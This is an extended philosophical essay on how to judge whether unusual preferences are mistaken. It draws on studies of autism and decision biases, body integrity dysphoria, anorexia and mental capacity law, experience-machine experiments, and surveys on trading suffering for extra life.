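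Carlsmith is happy to make a few paperclips for Clippy when he imagines it lying awake at night hoping for more. He loses most of his sympathy when he imagines Clippy as an unconscious factory that turns metal into paperclips, though he worries that this reaction is arbitrary, since the factory might have the same preferences.

Carlsmith's sympathy for Clippy also has limits that don't depend on whether it is conscious. He wouldn't build paperclip factories and let people on Earth die, even if distant star systems contained so many paperclip lovers that this would best satisfy preferences overall. Similarly, if enough sadists wanted someone to suffer in a patch of desert they would never see, a simple preference utilitarian would have to provide the victim. Carlsmith would refuse, and he concludes that even altruists impose their own values to some extent. He still thinks we should go a long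 way towards helping others on their own terms. Doing so also has practical benefits, since creatures with very different goals can gain from trading and living together in peace.

So Carlsmith limits the weight of Clippy's preference without accusing Clippy of any error. Conversely, an objectivist can think that someone is wasting his life counting blades of grass and still lend him a cushion to kneel on. An observer who discounts a preference should therefore say whether they think it is bad for the person or burdens everyone else too much. The two claims need different evidence, and the person can answer the first but perhaps not the second.

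### Does the preference fit the rest of the person?

With a real person, an observer can learn the psychology from evidence instead of inventing it. Street's treatment of conflicting judgments suggests what to look for. She describes someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also to live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts and she is allergic to them. Street thinks the judgment about her health takes priority because it is more deeply *hers*. It supports and is supported by many of her other judgments about what she has reason to do, while little else in her life depends on eating the chili.

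We can ask the same about an odd preference. Suppose a neighbour says that he doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays:

- **Feelings.** Does he sleep well on the Monday before a root canal, and is he calm in the dentist's chair?
- **Plans.** Does he book painful treatment for Tuesdays, and turn down an anaesthetic on that day if he has to pay for it?
- **Regrets.** Is he still glad on Wednesday that he chose Tuesday? When he has had to go on a Thursday instead, does he wish he hadn't?

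If the answers are all yes, his preference is part of how he lives, and he may be something like Indy. The dentist could test this further by hiding the date from him. Indy would still be calm, but a man whose preference depended on the word "Tuesday" would suffer. If the neighbour lies awake every Monday and swears every Wednesday that he will never do it again, his claim not to care doesn't match anything else about him and may be a boast or a theory he has talked himself into.

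This kind of check can separate people who behave similarly. Two men might each spend four hours a day counting blades of grass. One plans his holidays around famous lawns, turned down a promotion to have more time for counting, and is miserable during a drought. The other hides what he does, misses the friends whose dinners he cancels, and feels only a moment's relief before he has to start again. The first man has an unusual value, while the second seems to have a compulsion and might be grateful for help stopping.

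Poor fit is a warning only when a preference *conflicts* with the rest of a person's life. A taste for mint ice cream hardly connects with anything else, but there is nothing wrong with it. A recent convert's wish to pray five times a day may not fit her old habits yet, but she may be about to change them. An observer should also compare the preference with the person's actual feelings, not those most people would have. For example, a dentist who had never met anyone like Indy might mistake his calm for bravado.

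Good fit with a person's other attitudes doesn't rule out error either. A man who wrongly believes that his brother cheated him may have organised forty years of his life around the grudge, so his wish for revenge fits almost everything he feels and plans. Correcting him would take outside evidence, such as the family accounts. The preference of the woman who would rather starve also fits, because Gibbard described her so that nothing in her would conflict with starving. A subjectivist will conclude that she has reason to starve. An objectivist will say that she is wrong about what is worth wanting, but won't be able to show it by pointing to anything else she feels, plans or regrets.

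## People whose minds work differently

A doctor or psychologist who meets someone with an unusual preference may not know whether that person's mind works differently or whether they have a disorder that makes them want something they otherwise wouldn't.

### Autism and the wording of a choice

Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and relate to others. It may also affect how they make decisions, and not always for the worse.

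Suppose an experimenter gives you £50 and offers you a choice. You can keep £20 for certain, or take a gamble with a 40% chance of keeping the whole £50 and a 60% chance of keeping nothing. In other rounds, the experimenter offers the same choice but describes the certain option as losing £30. People tend to gamble more when they read "lose £30" than when they read "keep £20", although the certain option leaves them with £20 either way. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and few people would defend it as a considered preference.

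De Martino, Harrison and colleagues (2008) found in *Explaining Enhanced Logical Consistency during Decision Making in Autism* that the wording of a choice had less effect on autistic people. The team's conference abstract, *Enhanced Rationality & Behavioral Invariance in Autism* (Harrison, De Martino and colleagues, 2008), compares 14 autistic participants with 15 others. Skin responses, a sign of emotional arousal, differed between the two wordings in the non-autistic group but not in the autistic group.

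Shah, Catmur and Bird (2016), in *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder*, repeated the experiment with 20 autistic adults and 20 others. They matched the groups for alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own emotions that is common among autistic people, so that it couldn't explain any difference. The framing effect was again smaller in the autistic group, by 0.8 standard deviations. That is a large difference, but the original experiment found one of 3.62, which now looks like a considerable overestimate. The autistic participants in the second experiment still gambled more when they read about a loss.

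Molins, Ben-Hassen Jemni and colleagues (2024), in *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts*, compared 27 autistic adults with 25 others. These are the percentages of rounds in which each group gambled:

| | Certain option described as a loss | Certain option described as a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic adults | 35.5% | 30.5% |
| Other adults | 53.3% | 28.5% |

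The gap of 5 percentage points in the autistic group could easily be due to chance. All these samples are small, and the result may depend on how researchers run the task, but the difference has appeared more than once.

### Resisting a decoy

A larger experiment tested whether people keep the same preference when an irrelevant option changes. Suppose a shopper chooses between a USB drive that holds more and one that lasts longer. If the shop adds a third drive slightly worse than the first in both respects, hardly anyone buys it, but more people choose the first drive. If the shop instead adds a worse version of the second drive, more people choose the second. Someone who switches for this reason violates the principle that irrelevant options shouldn't affect a choice.

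In *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions*, Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark (2017) showed ten pairs of products to 90 autistic adults and 212 others. Each pair appeared twice, with a different decoy each time. The autistic participants were more likely to choose the same product both times, by 0.6 standard deviations. They were also less influenced by the decoy the first time they saw a pair, so they weren't just remembering their earlier answers and sticking to them.

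The groups weren't perfectly comparable. The autistic participants came from a university's research database and the others from a market research panel, and the autistic group scored much higher on a test of reasoning (10.8 out of 16, against 7.3). The difference in consistency remained after Farmer and colleagues adjusted for these scores. They also found a smaller difference, of about 0.3 standard deviations, between members of the general public with many autistic traits and those with few.

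Someone who ignores the decoy may miss useful information. A shopper who knows nothing about USB drives can learn from the other drives on the shelf, such as how long a drive usually lasts. Farmer and colleagues suggest that autistic people may avoid a bias partly by giving up this kind of information.

### Consistent but not more deliberate

Rozenkrantz, D'Mello and Gabrieli (2021), in *Enhanced rationality in autism spectrum disorder*, argue more broadly that autistic people's judgments are more objective and their decisions less biased than other people's. A popular explanation is that autistic people rely less on intuition and more on slow, careful thought.

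This explanation has not held up well. Taylor, Farmer and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Fast and Slow Processing in Autism*, gave 200 autistic and 200 non-autistic adults puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The two groups did about equally well, although the autistic participants described themselves as less intuitive. Bastan, Beck and Surtees (2024), in *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, found the same pattern with 24 people in each group.

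Neither team repeated the framing or decoy experiments, so their results don't contradict those findings. Autistic people may be less sensitive to certain kinds of context without being more rational in general. That fits Farmer and colleagues' data, in which autistic participants took longer to decide, but the extra time didn't explain their consistency.

### Giving when someone is watching

Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011), in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, asked people to decide whether to give money to charity at some cost to themselves. According to a summary by NEJM, ten autistic adults and eleven others took part, once alone and once in front of an observer. Only the non-autistic participants gave more when someone was watching. Both groups did better on a test of attention when the observer was there, so the autistic participants weren't simply unaware of being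 watched.

The experiment was tiny, but *Reputation management* (2013) reports the same result for charity with 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults. In another version, the observer received the donation and could later give something back. Autistic participants then gave more when watched, though the effect was smaller than in the non-autistic group. They could apparently think about their reputation when they had a reason to. *Audience effects* adds that about 30% of autistic people have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make an audience matter more. Results also differed in children. In *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, autistic children gave *less* when watched, and the audience made no difference to other children.

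A man who gives a charity £10 whether or not anyone is looking shows more clearly how much he cares about it than one who gives £10 in public and £5 in private. Giving less in private doesn't make the second man irrational, since he may knowingly value a good reputation.

### When most people make the mistake

In the framing experiments, most people's answers change with the wording even when nothing they care about has changed. The answers of autistic people, a small minority, change less, so their preferences are the less biased ones here. An observer who took the majority's answers as the standard would instead conclude that autistic people underreact to the word "lose". Most people can share a bias, so a preference isn't more likely to be an error just because few people hold it.

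We also shouldn't assume that the minority is always right, or that one standard fits every task. Molins and colleagues had the same participants play the ultimatum game, in which someone proposes how to split €20 and the player either accepts or leaves both with nothing. On average, autistic participants accepted about 21 of 45 offers and the others accepted 14. Earlier studies disagree about whether autistic people accept more offers.

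Molins and colleagues suggest that accepting unfair offers may be maladaptive, because rejecting them discourages selfishness. So they treat the less emotional choice as rational in the gambling task but as a possible problem in the game. Both judgments could be correct, but the researchers had fixed all the offers in advance, so no rejection could have taught anyone to be fairer. A player who turned down €3 because she cared more about fairness made no mistake, and neither did a player who accepted it because he cared more about the money.

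### Preferring to be alone

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists "absence of interest in peers" as an example of the social deficits found in autism. Some autistic people object that this treats a preference as a symptom. In 1998, an autistic activist made the point with a parody website, the Institute for the Study of the Neurologically Typical. It described a disorder whose sufferers were preoccupied with social concerns, obsessed with conformity and unable to cope well with being alone.

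The joke works because the manual's judgment depends on what most people enjoy. Suppose a man spends his weekends repairing clocks and turns down most invitations. If he looks forward to Saturday, enjoys it and doesn't feel lonely on Sunday night, it is hard to say what he is missing. His sister might be miserable living like this, but that isn't evidence that the life is bad for him.

Other autistic people make nearly the opposite complaint, that observers wrongly assume they want to be alone. Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar collected testimony of this kind in *Being versus Appearing Socially Uninterested* (2019). Some autistic people say they avoid eye contact because they find it overwhelming, and that they would like to have friends.

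It also helps to ask what kind of company the man with the clocks is turning down. He may refuse a noisy party but be glad to walk to a museum with one friend. He may also have stopped accepting invitations after years of teasing, in which case his solitude could be an adaptive preference. Someone could find out by offering him company he might like. If he tried it and still preferred the clocks, we would have no reason left to call his preference a deficit.

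### Wanting to lose a healthy limb

Some people want a surgeon to amputate a healthy arm or leg. The World Health Organization now classifies this as body integrity dysphoria. People with the condition can feel, use and move the limb but can't accept it as part of their body (Kasten, 2023, *The Girl Who Wants to Get Rid of Her Left Leg*). The causes of the condition are unknown.

The psychiatrist Michael First interviewed 52 people with this wish by telephone and published the results in 2005. The most common reason, which 33 of them gave, was that an amputation would make them feel restored to their true identity. Nine had already lost a limb, most by methods that could have killed them. According to *Xenomelia*, First's interviews established that the wish usually begins in early childhood and causes marked distress. *Body integrity identity disorder using augmented reality* reports that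 there is no evidence that the wish comes from psychosis, pain or thinking that the limb is ugly.

Six of First's participants had had the amputation they wanted. All six said they felt better than ever and no longer wanted an amputation. But six volunteers can't show us how often people regret it. Someone who regretted it might not have answered an advertisement for the study, or might not have wanted to tell a stranger about it.

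Researchers have also looked for differences in the brain. Paul McGeoch and colleagues (2011) touched the legs of four people who wanted an amputation while recording magnetic signals from their brains. Touching the unwanted part of a leg produced an unusually weak response in the right superior parietal lobule, which helps build a sense of one's own body. Leonie Hilti and colleagues (2013) found that the cortex in this region was thinner in 13 men who wanted a leg amputated than in 13 similar men who didn't.

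These differences make it less likely that the wish is a whim or a bid for attention. They don't show whether it is a disorder, because people who love music presumably have different brains from people who don't. The brain differences also may not have come first. *The hidden side of body integrity dysphoria* describes how people with the condition often bind up the leg or use a wheelchair to see what life without the leg would be like. Years of this might change how the brain represents the leg.

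### Could the wish be autonomous?

In 1997 and 1999, the surgeon Robert Smith amputated the healthy legs of two men at a hospital in Scotland. The hospital then stopped him from operating on a third. The philosophers Tim Bayne and Neil Levy defended such operations in *Amputees by Choice* (2005).

One of Bayne and Levy's arguments appeals to autonomy. Doctors let a competent Jehovah's Witness refuse blood, even if she will die. Bayne and Levy ask why doctors shouldn't also respect a long-standing and informed wish to lose a leg, which is much less drastic than dying. Such a wish need not rest on a delusion. A man with body integrity dysphoria knows that the leg is his, unlike some stroke patients, who insist that their arm belongs to somebody else. He says that the leg doesn't *feel* like his, which may be an accurate report.

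A critic can also object that nobody with two legs knows what it is like to have only one. Bayne and Levy think this standard is too high, because patients consent to many operations without having lived with the results. Someone who has spent months on crutches with one leg tied up may know better what to expect than most surgical patients.

The comparison with the Jehovah's Witness is also less convincing because she is refusing a treatment, whereas the man is asking a surgeon to cut off his leg. Respecting his values may give the surgeon a reason to agree, but it doesn't oblige her to. Sabine Müller argued in 2009 that the wish isn't autonomous, because it results from a neurological disturbance that the person can't control. She thinks doctors should try to restore the person's sense that the limb belongs to them.

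Müller's objection needs more than a cause in the brain, since every preference has one. It is stronger if the person also regards the wish as an affliction. Many do seem to suffer from it, but their suffering could be a reason to operate as well as a reason to distrust the wish. Bayne and Levy's second argument accepts this. They think amputation can be justified as a treatment if all of these conditions hold:

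- the person is suffering seriously because of the condition;
- amputation is likely to relieve the suffering;
- nothing less drastic would relieve it; and
- the relief is worth the loss of the limb.

The third condition also helps to show what the person wants. Suppose a harmless treatment could make the leg feel like his own. If he would take it, his wish for amputation is a derived preference: he wants the amputation in order to feel whole. Surgery would be a poor choice if the treatment existed. If he would refuse the treatment because he wants to have one leg, the preference looks more basic. A surgeon who still thought he was mistaken would have to explain why having one leg is bad for him, which is harder if Barnes is right that disability doesn't by itself make people worse off.

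No such treatment has yet proved effective, so the question is partly hypothetical. The uncertainty about it is still a reason for caution, because a better treatment may become available after the leg has been permanently lost.

### Thinness above life

People with anorexia nervosa severely restrict what they eat and fear gaining weight, and some die of the illness. Their refusal to eat could come from a false belief, such as that they are fat or in no danger. If so, correcting the belief might change their minds.

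In a series of papers from 2003 on, the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues reported interviews with ten girls and young women aged 13 to 21 who had received treatment for anorexia. Most did well on a standard interview that tests whether patients understand their illness and can reason about treatment. But some of them valued being thin more than staying alive. One explained that she hadn't really wanted to die, but that losing weight was the main thing. These patients come closer than one might expect to Gibbard's imaginary woman who would rather starve, though unlike her, real patients are often torn.

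Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is. A larger study by Elzakkers and colleagues assessed 70 women with anorexia. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* reports that clinicians judged that 46 of them had full mental capacity, meaning the ability to make their own decision about treatment, and that the other 24 had diminished capacity. The standard interview gave similar totals.

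A patient can pass such an interview and still be wrong about the facts. *First, do no harm* argues that patients are often good at listing the risks but fail to appreciate that the risks apply to them. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* describes patients who don't want to die but may not think death is close. If a woman says "people in my condition can die" but privately feels sure that she won't, she has misunderstood her situation, and we can say so without criticising her values.

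Starvation may also affect the mind directly. In the 1940s, Ancel Keys and colleagues put 36 healthy men on a semi-starvation diet for about six months. Many became depressed, irritable and obsessed with food. They didn't come to value thinness, so hunger alone doesn't explain anorexia. But these changes are a reason to wonder whether a starving patient would still want the same thing once fed.

### The dispute over pathological values

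Tan and her colleagues suggested that some patients' judgment fails because of *pathological values*, meaning values that come from the mental disorder itself. For example, a woman might care about thinness above everything else only because she has anorexia.

This would explain why the standard interviews can miss a pathological value. They check whether a patient understands and reasons, and a patient with such a value may do both well. But doctors then need a way to recognise one. *The ability to value* objects that it isn't for clinicians to decide which values are correct, so they can't find a patient incapable because of what she values. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* sets out a related charge of circularity. If doctors presume that a patient can't decide because she has anorexia, they don't need to listen to her reasons.

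Defenders can reply that they object to the value's origin, not its content. A fashion model who had always wanted to be thin for her career would have a similar value without the disorder. But a bad origin is only a clue that something else may be wrong, as it was with the woman who learned embroidery because her parents kept her out of school. It is also hard to separate a value from a disorder when the value is one of the disorder's main signs. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* notes that some patients feel anorexia is part of who they are.

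In practice, doctors disagree about the same patient. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, gave a written case to physicians who treat eating disorders. In Japan, 23% thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions, compared with 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States. Those who thought capacity was impaired put significantly more emphasis on pathological values. So a patient's right to refuse food may depend partly on her doctor's view of this philosophical dispute.

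A better sign of trouble is conflict within the patient. *The ability to value* notes that many patients say they care intensely about being thin but don't want to die. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* adds that some wish to recover but find they can't choose to. If a woman says she wants to finish her degree and have children, and that she hates what the illness makes her do, her doctor can appeal to her own aims. Conflict alone isn't proof, since people facing hard decisions are often torn, but it gives doctor and patient something to discuss besides whether thinness is worth dying for.

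### Should the recovered patient decide?

Many people who recover are glad that someone made them eat. The psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed in 1975 that one justification for treating people against their will is that they will later be grateful, an idea now known as the thank-you theory.

There is some evidence that patients' views change quickly. Angela Guarda and colleagues (2007) asked hospital patients with eating disorders whether they needed to be there. Of the 46 who first said they didn't, 20 had changed their minds two weeks later. That is a lot for two weeks, but a doctor deciding on the first day couldn't have known which patients would change their minds.

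Gratitude alone also can't show that a patient's earlier preference was biased. Arneson would be glad to have taken the pill that made him want only to read about science, but we still shouldn't give it to him secretly. If treatment works by changing what a patient values, she may approve of it afterward because her values changed. Patients who never recover are less likely to thank anyone, and if doctors count a patient as recovered only when she stops valuing thinness so highly, recovered patients are bound to agree with them.

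A recovered patient's account is better evidence that her earlier preference was biased when she can say what she had missed. "I thought I was in control, but I couldn't have stopped if I'd tried" and "I didn't believe I could die" both describe mistakes about herself, while "I care about different things now" describes only a change in values. Her account is also stronger evidence if her present values match those she had before she fell ill, because the illness then looks like an interruption. But many patients fall ill in their early teens, when they may not have had settled values to return to.

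### How the law draws the line

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions for people aged 16 and over who can't decide for themselves. Others must presume that a person has capacity, and must take all practicable steps to help them decide before concluding that they can't. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

A person lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes her unable to do at least one of these things:

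- understand the relevant information;
- retain it for long enough to decide;
- use or weigh it as part of making the decision; or
- communicate the decision.

If she lacks capacity, others must act in her best interests. They have to consider her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, but these don't settle the outcome. (The Mental Health Act 1983 separately allows doctors to treat some detained patients even if they do have capacity.)

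The Act seems to let patients decide by their own values. A woman may rank thinness above her health if she can understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate her decision. It is hard to tell whether someone who always reaches the same answer has weighed the information at all.

In *A Local Authority v E* (2012), the Court of Protection had to decide whether doctors could feed a 32-year-old former medical student with severe anorexia against her will. E was refusing food, taking only a little water and close to death. Years of treatment had failed, and her parents favoured respecting her wishes. The judge, Peter Jackson, accepted that she could understand and retain the relevant information and communicate her decision. But he found that her fear of gaining weight made her unable to meaningfully weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating. Keeping calories out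 of her body had become "the card that trumps all others". He decided that she lacked capacity and that feeding her, by force if necessary, was in her best interests.

The judge acknowledged that this reasoning may put someone with severe anorexia in a "Catch 22" in which deciding not to eat proves that she can't decide. If so, the Act's protection for unwise decisions would not help her.

Letting one consideration override all others isn't enough to show that someone hasn't weighed the alternatives. For a devout Jehovah's Witness, the prohibition on blood may matter more than anything else, including her life, and English law lets her refuse a transfusion. Perhaps she has considered what her death would mean for her children, while fear kept E from considering anything but her weight. The difference would then be in how they decided rather than in what they valued. But the choice looks the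 same in both cases, so a judge has to infer the difference from other evidence. A judge who can imagine dying for a religion but not for thinness may need less evidence to conclude that the patient with anorexia isn't weighing the alternatives. The judge's own values can affect the decision in this way even if nobody mentions them.

A doctor could make the inference safer by asking the patient to describe the best case for eating in her own words, and seeing whether she can stay with the subject or panics at once. The doctor could also ask whether she would get rid of the fear if she could. If she says yes, her answer is a reason to distrust the fear, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of thinness. If she calmly says no and explains what she would be giving up, it is much harder to overrule her without claiming that she values the wrong thing.

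The judge in E's case also considered what she might come to think. He called her life valuable and added, "She does not see it that way now, but she may in future." The only way anyone had proposed to find out was a long course of treatment that she was refusing.

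## Two disputed preferences put to the tests

Most people say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences. Tomasik's immediate reaction used to be "No, you're wrong! You're misassessing the tradeoff." He felt the same way about Ord's willingness to accept a day of torture for ten happy years. People who disagree with him about either choice can accuse him of the same mistake.

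### Refusing the experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the machine in 1974. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are floating in a tank. Once inside, you don't remember plugging in. Other people can use the machines too, so nobody needs you to stay behind. In a 1989 version, Nozick asked whether you would enter for the rest of your life.

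Hedonists about welfare think that only pleasure and pain make a person's life better or worse for them. If they are right, someone choosing selfishly should accept a life in Nozick's experience machine. But in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 66 of the 79 students given Nozick's case (84%) preferred reality. Many philosophers have taken refusals like these as proof that hedonism is false.

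Some people refuse because they have misunderstood the offer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of the students who refused had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Their refusal is weak evidence of whether they value reality. Philosophers seem no better at imagining the story as described. Guido Löhr found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

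An observer can also mistake a value for a misunderstanding. Weijers counted people who called the experience machine scary or unnatural as having overactive imaginations. The encyclopedia objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing it.

Near bias and deference might also explain some refusals. A person might refuse because plugging in would be frightening, much as people put off going to the dentist. Others may refuse because they think a life in the machine is self-indulgent, which is a moral judgment rather than one about what is good for them.

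### Starting inside the machine

Critics most often charge that people refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that this bias best explains their choice.

Felipe De Brigard tested the idea by reversing the starting point. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave it. He gave 24 students each version of the story, and The Chronicle of Higher Education reports these results:

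| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| They were in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13% figure for the reversed case. That figure exaggerates the bias because it comes from the version in which leaving meant going to prison, and someone could value reality a good deal and still not want to live in prison.

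The version with no information is a fairer comparison. Nearly everyone should have stayed if people cared only about keeping the life they had, and nearly everyone should have left if they cared only about reality. About half left, which suggests that both matter, although with only 24 students the true share could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

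But wanting to keep one's present life isn't always a bias. A woman who learns that her whole life has been a simulation may want to stay because, if she leaves, she will never again see anyone she has loved. Basil Smith raised this problem in 2011. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) tested how much relationships matter to people who start in reality. When 140 American adults were offered a machine in which they would meet only simulated people, 42% said that accepting would be best for them. Another 101 people were told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again, and 68% said that accepting would be best for them.

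Much of the refusal therefore seems to come from wanting to be with real people one already loves, which is hardly an error. But the second group may also have taken their friends' decisions as evidence that the machine was worth entering.

### How much of the refusal survives

In his earlier experiments, Weijers changed Nozick's story in steps and recorded how many more people favoured the machine each time:

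- Removing details that might distract people added 16 percentage points.
- Asking what would be best for a stranger, rather than for oneself, added 12 points.
- Saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither was the status quo, added another 12 points.

By the end, about 55% favoured the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's original scenario. The last step was the only one that removed the status quo without changing anything else. Weijers tentatively attributes about 25 percentage points to status quo bias, presumably because people care less about keeping a stranger's life as it is. But people may also take more risks with a stranger's life than with their own.

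About 45% still chose reality for the stranger, although life in the machine would have been far more enjoyable. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that people who chose the machine may also have valued reality but valued the extra pleasure more. He therefore told 81 people that the stranger would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

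The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland reasonably replies that he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Also, indifferent participants should have picked the machine about half the time.

A more serious limitation is that people in Rowland's case give up nothing by choosing reality, so even someone who suspected that reality might matter very slightly would choose it. The experiment therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

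Another experiment replaced the machine with a pill. The encyclopedia reports that Hindriks and Douven (2018) found in *Nozick's experience machine* that 29% of people would accept the machine and 53% the pill. The pill would make them feel better without cutting them off from the world, so the higher figure for the pill may be another sign that people value contact with reality. They may also be more used to pills.

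Status quo bias and misunderstanding probably explain some refusals, but not all. To find out whether they explain a particular woman's refusal, we could ask what she would choose for a stranger, or for herself if she had started in the machine or if all her friends had gone into it. If she understood the offer and chose reality every time, a hedonist could still think she was wrong, but would have to argue that reality isn't worth wanting.

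### Surveys on suffering and extra life

The blogger Scott Alexander was surprised by how often people disagreed with him about whether suffering is worse than death. As he notes in *Survey Results* (2016), on his blog Slate Star Codex, some moral theories would be more elegant if such disagreements arose only because people hadn't thought clearly about what they want. He put questions like these to his followers on social media, and asked them to choose whatever would be best for them selfishly:

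- Would you rather die painlessly now, or spend the rest of your life working 16 hours a day, every day, as a McDonald's cashier?
- Would you rather have ten more happy years, or live to 120 and be unhappy most of the time, though not suicidal?
- How sure would you have to be of going to heaven before you preferred a world with heaven and hell to one in which death is the end?

The 1,090 participants disagreed widely. On the last question, 320 wanted to be certain of heaven, while 69 would accept certain damnation. Happier people were slightly more likely to choose suffering over death. People's answers to different questions were only weakly related, so Alexander couldn't predict much about someone's view of the long unhappy life from their view of the cashier's job.

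These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a single deep attitude to suffering explains all the answers. But they don't show that the disagreements were about values, because people interpreted the questions differently. Several readers complained that they couldn't tell how unhappy "unhappy" was. One reader at first wanted to choose death over the cashier's job, but changed their mind after deciding that they could stop working and die whenever they liked, an option Alexander hadn't offered.

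People who write about extreme suffering sometimes cite a more striking result, that over 40% of people would refuse to burn for one minute, however many extra happy years they got in return. It comes from Tomasik's *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare*. In November 2015, Tomasik paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website $1 each to answer 11 questions. In one, a genie offers to add happy, youthful years to the end of your life if you first let it cover you in petrol and burn you for a minute. Participants could ask for up to 1 year, 1 to 5 years, 5 to 15 years, or between 15 and a trillion trillion trillion years, or refuse any number. The summary on Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, reports that almost half refused.

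Tomasik calls the survey a quick initial test and points out several weaknesses:

- Some people may have thought the genie was lying.
- Some may have expected to keep their burns, though he meant the genie to heal them.
- The enormous numbers among the answers may have influenced people's choices.
- Some may not have wanted extra years anyway, or may have cared less about them because they were far away.

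The survey also made someone who wanted 20 years tick the same box as someone who wanted a trillion. Tomasik had only 99 usable replies, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, and earlier ones about animal suffering may have primed people to take suffering seriously. The survey is some evidence that flat refusal is common, but we don't know how many people would still refuse after a careful explanation of the deal.

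### Errors that could affect either answer

Discounting the future could explain even a refusal of endless happiness. Suppose a woman of 30 expects to live another 50 years and discounts the future by a steady 5% a year. A happy year that starts in 50 years is worth 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.08, of a happy year now. If the genie offered her infinitely many happy years starting then, they would be worth 0.95<sup>50</sup>/(1 − 0.95), or about 1.5 happy years now. So she might refuse any number of years just because she wouldn't agree to burn in exchange for a year and a half of happiness.

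The genie could test whether discounting the future decides a person's answer by offering the happy years immediately and the burning afterwards. Reversing the order reverses the effect of discounting, as it does in Ord's trade. If the person gives the same answer in both orders, discounting probably doesn't decide it.

Either answer can also rest on a factual mistake. Someone who accepts may never have had a serious burn and may be picturing something like touching a hot pan. Someone who refuses may be picturing extra decades in a nursing home, although the genie promised youth. People may also differ in how happy they expect to be. If the happier people in Alexander's survey expected more enjoyable years than the others did, two people could disagree about a trade even if they weighed pain and pleasure the same way.

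We could check for such mistakes by asking people to describe the deal in their own words, including what the minute would feel like and what they would do with the extra years.

Feelings are harder to assess. A man who accepts might be suppressing his terror because he thinks a rational person should live as long as possible. A man who refuses might be reacting to the image of petrol and flames more than to the amount of pain. We could ask the second man whether he would accept a minute of equal pain caused by a harmless electrical signal. If he would, he was refusing something other than the pain. He might be squeamish, or he might care about what happens to his body.

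Deference could work in either direction as well. Tomasik found that women were more averse than men to the genie's deal, as he had predicted. Men and women might really want different things, or some of the men might have thought they ought to be tough. Someone might also refuse because people around them think it greedy to want more than a normal lifespan. Anonymous surveys remove some of this pressure, but not the part people have internalized.

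Ord and Tomasik might both pass all these checks. Each would then have good evidence that the other wasn't making one of the usual mistakes, and they would still disagree.

### Trying a little of the pain

Tomasik suggests that someone considering the torture trade might try some torture first. This appeals to the idea that people judge best when they know what they are choosing. But a trial risks trauma, memory is unreliable, and people may change their minds while they are in pain.

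Tomasik thinks most people would accept a second of torture in exchange for eternal bliss, but that if the torture were bad enough, they might take back their agreement during that second. He says we should take this change of mind seriously. People often trade mild suffering for mild pleasure and stand by the trade even while suffering, but during intense suffering they may stop thinking that any pleasure could be worth it. This is one of his reasons for considering a little extreme suffering far more serious than a lot of mild suffering.

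A person in agony knows better than anyone else how bad the pain is. But the trade also involves ten happy years, and someone who can think only about ending the pain is in a poor position to judge what those years are worth. A runner may want to quit at the twentieth mile of a marathon and be glad a few hours later that she didn't. We don't usually conclude that her wish to quit was her true preference.

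We also can't always side with the calmer judgment. A woman who planned to give birth without pain relief may ask for it during labour. A midwife who refused because the woman was calmer when she made the plan would be cruel. The woman may have been guessing how bad the pain would be, and she now has better information.

The case for Ord's preference would be strongest if he accepted the trade before a trial, during the worst part, and again a few weeks later. If he gave up only during the pain, he would be as divided as Joe was about the cake, and we could ask him afterwards whether he had learned something about the pain or just panicked.

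It also matters whether Ord could stop. If he could, he might leave after ten minutes and lose the ten years. If he couldn't, someone would have to go on torturing him while he begged them to stop. Agreeing in advance to have one's pleas ignored is a bigger commitment than agreeing to suffer, and a short trial that he could end at any time doesn't show that he would make that commitment.

Sampling the pain tests only half of the choice for someone who refuses the trade. She may be right about the torture but have no idea how good ten happy years could be, especially if she is depressed. We can't let her sample a decade, but treating any depression first might change her answer.

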